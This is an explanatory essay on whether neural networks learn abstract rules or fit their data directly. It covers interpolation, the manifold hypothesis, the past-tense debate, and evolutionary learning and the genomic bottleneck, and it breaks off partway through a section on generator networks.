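# Do Deep Networks Learn Abstract Structure or Fit Their Data Directly? Artificial and Biological Networks Compared

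## What would it mean for a network to learn structure rather than fit its data?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes on examples until the function gives the right answers. These networks also perform well on cases outside their examples, and researchers disagree about why. According to the direct-fit account, which Uri Hasson and colleagues set out in 2020 for both brains and artificial networks, a network fits a dense sample of the world and answers a new case based on how close it is to old ones. According to the structure-learning account, training finds compact rules, algorithms or variables that reflect how the data arose. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) takes a position between the two, arguing that networks do capture real regularities, though usually in fragments that each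 work over a limited range.

### Networks and their training

A network is made of layers of units, and each unit holds a number. A unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The most common function keeps positive totals and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of an image, and the last gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and the pattern of activity an input produces there is the network's representation of that input. With the most common nonlinear function, the whole network computes a surface made of flat pieces joined at their edges. Freeborn observes that networks are therefore literally curve fitters. This is true, but it settles little about whether they learn structure, because a fitted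 curve can follow a rule.

Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's answers fall from the correct ones on the training data, and gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every activity in this procedure. The procedure is hard to understand because there are so many of them and because of how they interact. To find out whether the network has learned anything that applies beyond its training examples, researchers hold back a separate set of examples, the test data. Correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data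 is called generalisation.

Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit the training data. In *From Horner's rule to neural networks*, Pareschi (2026) uses school algebra to show how this affects fitting. Fitting a polynomial with p coefficients to n data points means solving Va ≈ y, where y lists the target values, a the coefficients, and V the powers of x at each data point. With fewer coefficients than points there is generally no exact solution, and with equal numbers and distinct points there is exactly one. With more coefficients than points there are infinitely many, and the fitting procedure selects one of them. The dispute over whether networks learn structure or fit their data is largely about which solution training selects.

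### A table, a smooth fit and a rule

Addition modulo 113 illustrates the alternatives. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. So 40 and 50 give 90, while 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Suppose a network trains on 4,000 of them and by the end gets all 4,000 right.

The network might have stored a table of the answers it was trained on. It could then only guess on the other 8,769 pairs, and would be right about once in 113 tries. A table covering all the pairs would need about 87,000 bits.

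The network might instead have fitted a smooth surface whose height at each pair of numbers is the answer. Most of the surface is an even slope, so neighbouring pairs give a good estimate of the answer for an unseen pair. But where the sum passes from 112 to 113, the correct answer drops from 112 to 0. A smooth surface cannot follow such a sudden drop, so the network will give intermediate values for unseen pairs close to it.

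Or the network might have learned the rule, in which case it gets every pair right. All three networks would give the same answers on the 4,000 training pairs.

In arguments about fitting and structure, people often conflate three questions that are separate in this example: whether the training process is blind, what kind of thing it produces, and what range of inputs the product works on.

Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and no step in it refers to a rule behind the data, but the network it produces may still follow one. *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (Rumelhart and McClelland, 1986) illustrates this with a honeycomb, an example taken from the psychologist Elizabeth Bates. Balls of wax press against one another and form a regular structure that a rule describes, although the mechanism contains no statement of that rule.

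Blind training can produce any of the three products. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* shows how to produce the table by shuffling the labels on a standard set of handwritten digits, so that an image of a 4 may carry the label 9, and then training as usual. The training loss falls just as it does with the correct labels, but performance on new digits never improves because the network can only memorize the list. Freeborn obtained the smooth fit by training a small network with two hidden layers of 24 units on 262,144 points sampled from a formula for a hilly landscape. The result was a good approximation made of flat facets.

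Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a learner that must both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it. A hidden "teacher" labels most inputs +1 or −1 by a fixed formula, the sign of a weighted sum, and a coin flip labels the remaining fraction ε. The learner isn't told which labels are random. The researchers measure its error on new inputs, judged by the teacher's formula, and its error on the coin-flip labels it saw in training. With enough spare capacity and the right penalty on large weights, a single learner can recover the formula and also remember the exceptions. In a version with small photographs, learners with fixed features had to trade one ability against the other, while deeper networks that learned their own features did so much less. The same network may therefore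 use a rule for some inputs and a memorized table for others.

Even a rule may be correct only within a limited range. "Add, and subtract 113 if the total reaches 113" is correct for all 12,769 pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. For 150 and 200, it gives 237, but the correct remainder is 11. The smooth surface, extended along its upper slope, also gives 237. Two rules can agree on every case in a domain and differ outside it, so finding a rule inside a network does not show where else the rule holds.

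Defenders of both accounts can accept that training adjusts a network to reduce its error without aiming at the underlying structure. They disagree about what training produces, and about whether the trained network works only on inputs close to many of its training examples.

### Two senses of interpolation

The word "interpolation" has caused much confusion here because it has two technical meanings. In the mathematics of fitting, as in Pareschi, an interpolating solution passes through every training point with zero training error, which can more plainly be called exact fitting. In the other sense, interpolation means predicting a new case that lies among the training examples, while extrapolation means predicting one outside their range. The stored table fits its training examples exactly but cannot interpolate in this second sense.

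"Among the examples" needs a definition too. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used a strict one, counting a new case as interpolation only if it falls inside the convex hull of the training set, the region a tight wrapping around the points would enclose. They applied a known theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. The chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to zero as d grows, unless the number of points exceeds about 2^(d/2)/d, which is some eleven trillion at d = 100. They found the same pattern in the hidden layer of a trained image network. When they looked at 10 of its 512 units, 90 per cent of ImageNet test photographs lay inside the hull of the training photographs, but with 30 units only 1 per cent did. They concluded that working networks practically always extrapolate.

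Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the earlier work had measured extrapolation in the wrong space. For example, two neurons might each respond most strongly to a different position along a line. When the activity of one is plotted against that of the other, the positions between two training positions trace an arc that misses the straight segment joining the two training points. The hull definition therefore counts all of these positions as extrapolation, even though they lie between the training positions on the line. Bonnasse-Gahot used a second network to compress the 128-unit final hidden layer of several image classifiers, and found that four to eight dimensions were enough to preserve their accuracy. In that smaller space, most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

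Reducing the dimensions of data can itself make points appear to lie inside a hull when they do not. Balestriero and colleagues had shown that common methods do this to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's accuracy check partly addresses this concern, since the few remaining dimensions evidently hold the information the classifier uses. The more telling result, which does not depend on hulls, is that the network was more likely to classify a test image correctly the closer the image lay to training images, and this effect was stronger in better networks. This matches what the direct-fit account predicts, at least for the two small image collections in the study.

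### The manifold hypothesis

This exchange rests on the manifold hypothesis, the claim that natural data occupy a thin, smooth, low-dimensional region (a manifold) of the much larger space in which a computer encodes them. *Deep Learning with Python* again uses handwritten digits as its example. A grid of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows 256^784 images, and almost all of them look like static. The images that look like digits form a connected region: a slightly altered digit is still a digit, and a path of intermediate digits links any two.

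Interpolating along a manifold differs from interpolating between raw inputs. Averaging the pixels of a 3 and a 7 overlays the two images, and the result is usually not a digit. Moving from the 3 to the 7 along the manifold bends the strokes gradually, so each intermediate image looks something like a digit. In Chollet's view, a network learns an approximation of the manifold, as if flattening a crumpled sheet of paper, and then interpolates along it between its training examples.

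In modular addition, the corresponding step is to rearrange the numbers. On the number line, 112 and 0 are at opposite ends, with 56 midway between them. If the numbers are arranged around a circle, like the hours on a clock, 112 sits next to 0. The angle of the answer is then the sum of the two input angles, and the sudden drop from 112 to 0 disappears. A smooth fit in these coordinates can get all 12,769 pairs right, and no test on those pairs would distinguish it from the rule. Whether a network "merely interpolates" therefore depends on the coordinates it uses, and finding good ones may be most of what it has to learn. A network that receives each number as a separate symbol is given neither the line nor the circle. Finding out what trained networks do with this task requires experiments on their internal activity.

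The manifold hypothesis has mathematical weaknesses. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) calls the name a mistake because most real data are low-dimensional but branch and change dimension from place to place, which a true manifold does not do. For example, three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) raises a more serious problem. It shows that any finite set of points, with any consistent distances between them, fits almost without distortion on some smooth two-dimensional surface, provided the surface can have as many holes and as much curvature as the data require. Assuming only that a manifold is smooth and low-dimensional therefore puts almost no constraint on the distances in a finite dataset. The claim that a network interpolates on the data manifold has real content only if it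 also limits how sharply the manifold may bend and how close it may come to touching itself.

### The past-tense debate

Psychologists and linguists had much of this argument in the 1980s, over how children learn the past tense of English verbs. Children who have been saying "came" begin to say "comed", and they readily give "ricked" as the past tense of an invented verb, "rick". Many took this as proof that a child acquires a rule. Rumelhart and McClelland built a network with a single layer of adjustable connections, from features of a verb's sounds to features of its past tense, and trained it on pairs such as "go" and "went". The network handled both regular and irregular verbs and went through a phase of making errors like the children's, although it stored no rule.

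The psychologist Steven Pinker and his allies replied that people have two mechanisms, a memory for irregular forms and a rule that adds "-ed" to anything classed as a verb. In 2002 McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, listed where the predictions conflict. If there is a separate rule, children should acquire it suddenly, it should apply regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to remove it alone. They judged that the evidence went against the rule on all three counts, though McClelland was a party to the dispute. Some of the data could support either view. On one description, a boy's use of the regular ending rose from 0 to 100 per cent within three months, though the 100 per cent figure rested on eight observations. On another, his use rose from 24 to 44 per cent over six months.

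The early network was also inaccurate. Its critics estimated that it preferred the correct form for about 67 per cent of verbs, and it produced blends such as "ated". Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, repeated the exercise with the translation networks of their own day and got about 99 per cent of unseen regular verbs right. Unseen irregulars mostly came out regular ("throwed"), as one would expect from a speaker who had never met them. These results answer the complaint about accuracy but don't establish how the network worked, and they expressly declined to say whether it used rules.

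Making networks respond like people has proved harder. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, retrained the same design from different random starting weights and compared its answers on invented verbs with human volunteers' answers. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 depending on the starting weights, and even the pooled results matched people less well than an older model built from explicit rules. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports a similar outcome for a newer type of network on Spanish verbs, using human data from 107 native speakers and 15 invented verbs.

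None of these comparisons separates a rule from analogy with stored examples, because the two give the same answers for regular words, much as the table and the rule do on the 4,000 training pairs. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) looked for words on which they differ. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" nearly always take "-ity" and those in "-ish" take "-ness", but those in "-ive" and "-ous" vary. The researchers fitted a rule-based model and an analogy-based model to the training text of GPT-J, an older language model whose training data are public, and compared how well they predicted GPT-J's choices for 200 invented adjectives. The two models did equally well on the regular classes. The best analogy model matched GPT-J 70 per cent of the time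 for "-ous", against 66 per cent for the best rule model, and the figures for "-ive" were 69 and 66, a gap that could be chance. Word frequency is stronger evidence for analogy than these margins. Even among regular words, GPT-J's preference for the correct form varied with how often the word had appeared in its training text, and a rule that treats every adjective in a class alike would not explain this variation.

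## What is the direct-fit account, and what supports it?

GPT-J's sensitivity to word frequency is what we would expect if it handled new cases by their similarity to old ones. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argued that brains and artificial networks both work this way. They took the name "direct fit" from the psychologist James Gibson's "direct perception", the idea that animals pick up the information they need to act without first reconstructing the world in their heads. On their account, a learner reduces its error on very many examples without explicitly modelling the process that generated them.

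### Ideal fit, overfit and direct fit

Suppose some noisy measurements come from a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x². A straight line has too few parameters to fit them. Hasson and colleagues call a parabola whose three parameters are estimated from the data an ideal-fit model. It can predict points far outside the measured range as long as the same formula holds there. A model with many more parameters can pass through every measurement, noise included, and swing wildly in between, which they call explosive overfit. The discussion in statistics textbooks usually ends here, with a warning against large models.

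A direct-fit model also has far more parameters than it seems to need, but regularisation keeps the fitted curve close to the true one between the measurements. Regularisation is anything in training that favours smoother or sparser solutions, such as a penalty on large weights. Prediction needs only local operations, such as averaging the nearest known cases, and it becomes unreliable beyond the measured range.

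This weakness matters less as the data grow. Recognising a face in profile is extrapolation for a learner that has seen faces only from the front. If the learner has seen many faces from every angle, the profile lies among earlier examples and recognising it is interpolation. Hasson and colleagues call the region that the examples cover the interpolation zone. Their main claim is that dense and broad sampling can widen this zone until a learner rarely needs to leave it.

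They give five conditions for direct fit to work. The world must have stable structure, since nobody could learn to recognise faces if people occasionally swapped features. The learner must sample that world densely and widely. It needs a high-dimensional code, in which many units together represent each feature and similar things produce similar patterns of activity. Its objective function, the quantity that training improves, must favour useful distinctions, such as a person's identity over the number of their freckles. Finally, regularisation must prevent explosive overfit. They use the first condition to explain why a network that can memorise randomly labelled images still generalises when the labels are correct.

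### The sine-wave experiments

To illustrate the argument, Hasson and colleagues trained a network with one input, three hidden layers of 300 units each and one output, for a total of about 180,600 weights. The training data were 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave, with x between −5 and 5. They tested the network on 10,000 new points with x between −15 and 15. Within the training range, the network predicted as well as the sine formula itself, which has a single free parameter, but it predicted poorly outside that range.

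In a second version, the values followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5. Outside that range, they followed a random walk, a curve built up from random steps. The researchers retrained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points across the whole range. Extending the sine formula beyond −5 and 5 would have given badly wrong predictions. The data between −5 and 5 fit both versions equally well, so they cannot determine which continuation is correct.

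A third version used a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries information forward. It received 100 values covering one second of a sine wave and had to predict the next 100. The training waves ran at 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out exactly 3 and 4. The network could continue new waves at 3 and 4 cycles per second but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6. Hasson and colleagues count the successes as interpolation, because 3 and 4 lie between frequencies in the training data. But the network was predicting values later in time than any it had received from that wave, which many people would call extrapolation.

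### What the failure outside the range depends on

The first experiment would probably have failed with any training data from that range, because of the kind of units in the network. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, studied the activation function, the nonlinear step in each unit. With the most common one, called ReLU, the network's surface has a finite number of flat pieces, and far enough out the last one simply continues in a straight line. They proved that for an input at distance z in direction u, the network's output f satisfies

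f(zu) − (zW_u u + b_u) → 0 as z → ∞

where W_u and b_u are constants that depend only on the direction. They also proved that networks with another common function, tanh, level off to a constant. Neither kind can continue a sine wave indefinitely.

They then replaced the activation function with x + sin²(ax)/a, a rising line with a ripple, which they named Snake. A network of Snake units fitted a sine wave and continued it at the correct frequency but with a slightly wrong amplitude. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FAN*, put sine and cosine units alongside ordinary ones in each hidden layer, and the network learned their frequencies during training. It continued periodic functions beyond the training range, where an ordinary network and a transformer, the design behind most language models, failed. They concluded that it could understand periodicity and was not merely memorising, but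 they had built sine and cosine functions into it.

A network with periodic units can still have trouble finding the right period. In *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022) trained a single Snake unit to learn a Snake curve with frequency 1, starting from a random frequency between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs got stuck at a nearby wrong value, and only a small fraction reached 1. Larger Snake networks often increased the frequency and used the units almost as straight lines to join the training points. Recurrent networks that predicted each value from earlier ones did better. After training on 0 to 12π, they continued a wave fairly well towards 23π, though their accuracy fell with distance.

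In *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values*, Powell, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2025) kept ordinary units and changed the input. They wrote each number between 0 and 1 as a string of binary digits and gave the network one digit per input. After training on about 7,000 points below 0.7, a network with five layers of 512 units could continue sine, triangle, sawtooth and square waves up to 1. Given the plain number instead, the same network could not fit even the training data. The method worked for one wave at a time and only up to a fixed limit, and it was much less accurate with 17 cycles in the full range than with 24. The researchers offer no mechanism, but each binary digit, plotted against the number, is a square wave, so the input already contains periodic signals.

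The sine failure therefore reflects the inductive bias of a particular kind of network and input, and does not show that networks in general have this limit. The successes are only modest evidence for the structure-learning account, because in most of them the researchers supplied the periodicity. An ordinary network has no built-in preference for repeating a pattern, and a short stretch of data is not enough to create one.

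### Dense sampling of faces

Hasson and colleagues also discuss a more realistic case, FaceNet, a face-recognition network that Google researchers published in 2015. It takes an image of 220 × 220 pixels in three colours, which amounts to 145,200 numbers, and reduces it to 128 numbers. Training adjusts some 140 million weights so that images of the same person are close together in the 128-dimensional space and images of different people are further apart. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, the network could recognise people who were not in the training data, and it scored between 95 and 99 per cent on common benchmarks.

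Hasson and colleagues attribute FaceNet's accuracy to the density and diversity of its training images, but 200 million images are sparse even in 128 dimensions. A grid with ten points along each dimension would need 10^128 points, and 200 million points would fill such a grid in only about eight dimensions. If interpolation explains FaceNet's accuracy, faces must differ in relatively few ways that matter for identity, and the network must have learned coordinates that capture those differences. Hasson and colleagues accept that the 128-dimensional space reflects the structure of faces, but they treat this structure as a property of the world and warn against crediting it to the network.

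The direct-fit account also predicts that the same face-recognition network would recognise East Asian people less well if its training data included no East Asian faces, as happens with people who have grown up seeing mostly Western faces. If the network were trained on a few million images of 5,000 people, roughly the number of faces a person knows, its performance should become more like a human's.

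### The parallel with natural selection

Natural selection produced wings and retinas without any understanding of flight or light. Hasson and colleagues see learning as a similarly blind process, and they match its parts to those of natural selection as follows.

| Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|
| Organisms overproduce varied offspring, which try out many solutions. | Learners take in many varied samples of their environment. |
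| Genes preserve earlier adaptations, and mutations adjust them. | Neural circuits preserve earlier learning, and plasticity adjusts their connections. |
| The genetic code can combine to produce very diverse organisms. | High-dimensional networks can express very diverse functions. |
| Natural selection penalises harmful variations. | Objective functions reinforce useful behaviour. |
| The process repeats over generations. | The process repeats over the experiences of a lifetime. |

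The first row compares variation among candidate solutions in evolution with variation in the data in learning, which are different things. Unlike natural selection, gradient descent also keeps a single candidate and calculates which way to change it. The parallel does show that a blind process can produce something well adapted, but both sides accept that.

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, Elber-Dorozko objects that the comparison plays down important differences in how brains and networks acquire their abilities. Many of the brain's abilities are side effects of other adaptations. Elber-Dorozko compares modeling such an ability on its own to modeling a light bulb as a radiator because it gives off heat. The model produces heat, but by the wrong mechanism, because the bulb was designed to give light. People can play chess although evolution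 did not adapt their brains for it, so a network trained only to play chess is unlikely to play it the way a brain does.

Hasson and colleagues use the comparison with evolution to reject three assumptions common in cognitive psychology. One is that the brain has scarce computing resources and must therefore use compact codes. They reply that a cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 50,000 neurons with some 6,000 adjustable connections each, or about 300 million connections, and that the whole brain has over 100 trillion.

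Another assumption, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous, is that what a child sees and hears is too limited to learn from without built-in knowledge. Hasson and colleagues answer that a child hears several million words a year and sees everyday objects from thousands of angles. For vision, they have some independent support from *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, which concludes from simulations that direct-fit learning is "a viable strategy for learning how to see". Their answer is weaker for language, because GPT-2, their example of a direct-fit language model, trained on 40 gigabytes of text, far more than a child hears. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, which Hasson co-wrote, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a person would need thousands of years to read the training text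 of newer models, but add that networks seem able to learn some syntax from the amount of language a child receives.

The remaining assumption is that learners get too little feedback. The success of language models supports Hasson and colleagues' case against it. A learner that predicts the next word, or the next moment of a scene, soon receives the correct answer without a teacher.

### Rules as by-products

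When researchers find a simple, interpretable rule or variable in a trained network, Hasson and colleagues regard it as a by-product of the data. A search inside their sine-wave network might find something resembling a sine function, but only because they used one to generate the training points, and the network does not use it to extrapolate. Similarly, they argue that if an experimenter varies one feature of a stimulus and finds neurons that track it, the result may reflect the experiment's design more than how the brain works.

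This argument combines a claim about where a rule comes from with a claim about what it does. Defenders of the structure-learning account also hold that networks get their rules from data. The two sides disagree about whether the network's computation depends on the rule. The sine experiment provides little evidence on this, because the researchers tested the network's outputs and did not intervene on its internal activity. A network could also use a rule within its training range without being able to apply it outside that range.

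By 2026 critics had raised a related objection, that the direct-fit account confuses how a network learns with what it learns, since statistical training might still produce rules. Nastase and colleagues reply that language models learn conventions instead. They define a rule as a compact, symbolic abstraction "designed to extrapolate beyond experience", and a convention as a complex statistical regularity in behaviour that a learner picks up from experience. For example, English speakers say "he drove her crazy" or "he drove her bananas" but not "he drove her sad", although "he made her sad" is fine. According to Nastase and colleagues, a language model learns this pattern the same way it learns that verbs agree with their subjects, with no separate mechanism for the more regular cases.

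Nastase and colleagues offer some evidence from inside the models. Certain attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier words, appear to pick out the direct object of a verb. Their activity also depends on whether the object makes sense with that verb, which would not affect a purely grammatical rule. This counts against pure symbolic rules, but it doesn't show that the network relies on a mass of conventions. The network might instead carry out a compact procedure with continuous numbers, which would be neither under these definitions. Nastase and colleagues also allow that some circuits may approximate familiar syntactic operations.

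In 2020, Hasson and colleagues thought direct fit could explain fast, automatic abilities such as recognising faces or speaking, which psychologists call System 1. Deliberate reasoning, or System 2, lets people find general rules, invent mathematics and deal with entirely new situations, and direct-fit models seemed unable to do this. Hasson and colleagues suggested that System 2 must somehow grow out of System 1, but left open how. By 2026, Nastase and colleagues described language models as matching or exceeding people on a range of tasks, including reasoning. They still listed differences from human learners, such as the models' much greater need for data and, in most cases, their lack of a body or any way to explore the world. If these models are direct-fit systems, direct fit can produce more of System 2 than its proponents expected. It is equally possible that training on so much text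 produces more than direct fit.

### Could "it only interpolates" be false?

In the first sine experiment, the interpolation zone is easy to identify because x is the only input. With photographs or sentences, researchers have to choose the space in which to measure closeness, and that choice can determine whether a case counts as interpolation. Powell and colleagues encoded numbers in binary, which makes every input a corner of a high-dimensional cube. By the hull definition, their network therefore extrapolates even when a new number falls between two training numbers. The same case would be interpolation if the input were the plain number.

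The claim that networks interpolate risks becoming impossible to refute if the interpolation can take place in a space the network has learned. In modular addition, for example, a network can learn to place the numbers on a circle, and interpolating around that circle gives the same answers as following the rule.

*Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) calls such a space "an imaginary feature space". It objects that test images lie outside the hull of the training images even in the feature spaces that trained networks actually produce. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports this for a learned space of 64 dimensions. The problem remains even if the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold. Balestriero and colleagues showed that for data on a one-dimensional curve, the number of samples needed to place new points inside the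 hull still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve bends through.

These findings count against the hull version of the claim, but Hasson and colleagues usually describe interpolation as closeness to past examples, and the evidence supports that version better. Bonnasse-Gahot found that errors were linked to an image's distance from the training images, but that whether the image lay inside the hull predicted errors poorly.

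Closeness can explain something only if researchers define the space and the measure of distance before they look at the errors. The direct-fit account then predicts that accuracy will fall as new cases get further from the training data, even where the underlying rule still holds. The predictions about faces come close to this standard because they specify the gap in the training data in advance. If a network trained only on front views recognised profiles just as well, that would be evidence against the account, unless its defenders then redefined the space so that profiles counted as close to front views.

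## Does evolution only fit, and what does it supply before learning begins?

Hasson and colleagues base their parallel between learning and evolution on the premise that evolution is "a blind fitting process". Natural selection keeps whatever works in the present environment and cannot favour a trait for benefits that come only later. Some biologists argue, however, that evolution picks up regularities from past environments that help organisms adapt to new ones. Evolution also complicates the comparison between brains and artificial networks, because it gives an animal's brain a great deal of structure before the animal begins to learn.

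### How evolution could learn

*How Can Evolution Learn?* (Watson and Szathmáry, 2016) argues that evolution can learn in the sense learning theory describes, by acquiring knowledge from past experience through small adjustments and using it in new situations. *Evolutionary Connectionism*, which develops the argument more fully, holds that this knowledge lies in the relationships between an organism's parts, much as a neural network's knowledge lies in its connections.

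Genes switch one another on and off, so a single mutation can change several traits together. Which traits change together depends on the regulatory connections between genes, and these connections evolve too. If selection repeatedly favours two traits in combination, it will also favour connections that make them appear together. This resembles Hebbian learning, in which a neural network strengthens the connection between units that are active at the same time. The connections come to record which traits were favoured together in the past, and later mutations tend to produce forms that fit this record. Selection still acts only on present conditions, but past selection affects which variants arise.

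In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) tested whether such a record helps a population in environments it has never met. They simulated a gene network that turns an embryo's pattern of gene activity into an adult form, drawn as a cartoon insect with four body parts. Each part has 16 possible states, but only two are well formed, such as forewings present and forewings absent. With two good states for each of the four parts, there are 16 well-formed insects. These form eight pairs of exact opposites, and the researchers kept one insect from each pair to make a class of eight.

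Only three of the eight ever served as targets for selection, and the target switched every K generations. At each step, the program made small random mutations and kept them if they raised the fitness

f = ½(1 + P·S/N) − λc

where P is the adult form and S the current target, each a list of N trait values. The first term runs from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. In the second, c is the cost of the connections between genes and λ is the weight given to that cost, which was zero in the first runs. Afterwards, the researchers froze the connections, started development from 5,000 random embryos and counted the adult forms that resulted.

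The outcome depended on how fast the target switched. When it switched every 2 generations, the network produced a single form that combined the most common traits and matched none of the three targets. When it switched every 4 million generations, the network produced only the first target. At intermediate rates, such as every 40,000 generations, it produced all three targets and three insects from the class that had never been targets. These new forms were rarer, and no switching rate produced the whole class.

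Kouvaris and colleagues compare the failures at very fast and very slow rates to underfitting, and the preference for past targets at intermediate rates to overfitting. In the intermediate runs, the network's forms at first came to match both the three targets and the whole class more closely. Later, they kept getting closer to the targets but matched the class less well. Remedies from machine learning reduced this overfitting. Random noise in the targets delayed the decline, and a penalty on strong connections, the counterpart of one on large weights, prevented it. A penalty that removes weak connections altogether worked best, and with it the network produced all eight insects. Traits within a body part go together in every target, but links between parts mostly reflect the researchers' choice of three targets. The penalty removed the links between parts and kept those within them.

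Selection that responds only to the present can therefore find structure that extends beyond its past targets, at least in a simulated world that suits it. These insects consisted of independent parts, which a preference for few connections favours. When that preference was too strong, the network learned nothing useful. The new insects were also only new combinations of parts that selection had already favoured.

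### Goals that change but share sub-goals

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found in 2005 that the way goals change also affects what evolves. A 2007 follow-up, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, summarises their simulations. Networks that evolved under a fixed goal usually had no separate modules, and even a network that started out modular soon gained connections that made it fitter but less modular. When the goal kept changing but each new goal combined the same sub-goals differently, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal and adapted quickly to each change by rewiring the connections between modules.

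For example, a circuit might first have to compute whether the inputs differ within both of two pairs, and later whether they differ within at least one. Both goals require comparing the inputs within each pair, so a circuit with one module per pair has to change only its last step. A circuit without modules may do equally well on either goal alone, so selection for a fixed goal need not favor modules.

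Evidence from nature is less clear. Bacteria from variable habitats seemed to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* questioned this finding. Modularity may not require changing goals. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* proposes that modules also evolve when one genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity in different parts of a body, because modules let a new pattern appear without disturbing the old ones.

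*Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that gene networks, metabolic networks and ecosystems can reorganise their own connections without selection, in a way equivalent to associative learning, and that selection may sometimes only preserve the resulting adaptations. It argues that these systems meet the conditions for this process, but does not show that the process has shaped real organisms.

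### Innate behaviour

Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Selection favours such innate abilities. If one species has 98 per cent of its mature ability at birth, and an otherwise equal rival starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up, the first will lose fewer young, breed sooner and eventually displace the second. Learning has the advantage where conditions change within a lifetime. For example, evolution can make a fruit-eating animal look for trees, but each animal has to learn where the local groves are.

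Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that runs across generations and learning as an inner loop within one life. On this view, training an artificial network from random weights has to accomplish what both loops do, so comparing it with a child's learning alone is misleading. Midler and Vazquez (2026) also treat evolution as a way to improve the starting condition for learning. They contrast this with the genetic algorithms common in deep learning, which evolve weights that perform the task without further learning.

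The case for innate behaviour is strongest for insects and other short-lived animals. Zador accepts that humans are an outlier, with perhaps the longest period of learning of any animal, and that innate and learned abilities usually work together. Rat pups, for instance, have working place cells (neurons that respond to particular locations) the first time they explore outside the nest, but these cells form new responses whenever the rat enters a new environment.

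### Why the genome cannot list the brain's connections

If behaviour is innate, the genome must specify the circuits behind it. A small worm's genome could list every connection. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) points out that the worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table with one bit for every possible connection needs 302², or about 91,000, bits. The worm's genome holds about 200 million bits, enough for about 2,000 such tables.

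The human brain is a different matter. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, and since each is one of four kinds, it carries two bits:

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits

Zador assumes 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the target of one connection means picking out one neuron among 10¹¹, which takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37, bits:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

The list of connections is therefore about 600,000 times too large for the genome. (Zador puts the factor at a million or more, slightly higher than these figures give.) *Lost in translation* uses a more conservative estimate of one bit per synapse, or 10¹⁴ bits in all, which is still about 17,000 times more than the genome can hold.

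Zador concludes that the genome must contain rules for wiring a brain. These rules can be very short: "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to build a grid of any size. He also suggests that the genome's limited capacity, which he calls the genomic bottleneck, may be useful because wiring rules that fit through it are more likely to be general. However, the arithmetic alone does not show that the genome contains good rules, since much of the wiring could be random or depend on experience. *Lost in translation*, for example, concludes from the same gap that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. Zador's argument therefore also needs the evidence from innate behaviour, which shows that the genome does specify some complicated abilities.

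### Squeezing a network through a bottleneck

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a small set of rules could specify a network that works before it learns. They briefly trained a full network on a task, then trained a much smaller network, the generator, to predict each of the full network's weights from binary labels for the two neurons the weight connects. The generator never received an image. Its predictions became the full network's new starting weights, and the researchers repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. The tasks below each have ten categories, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

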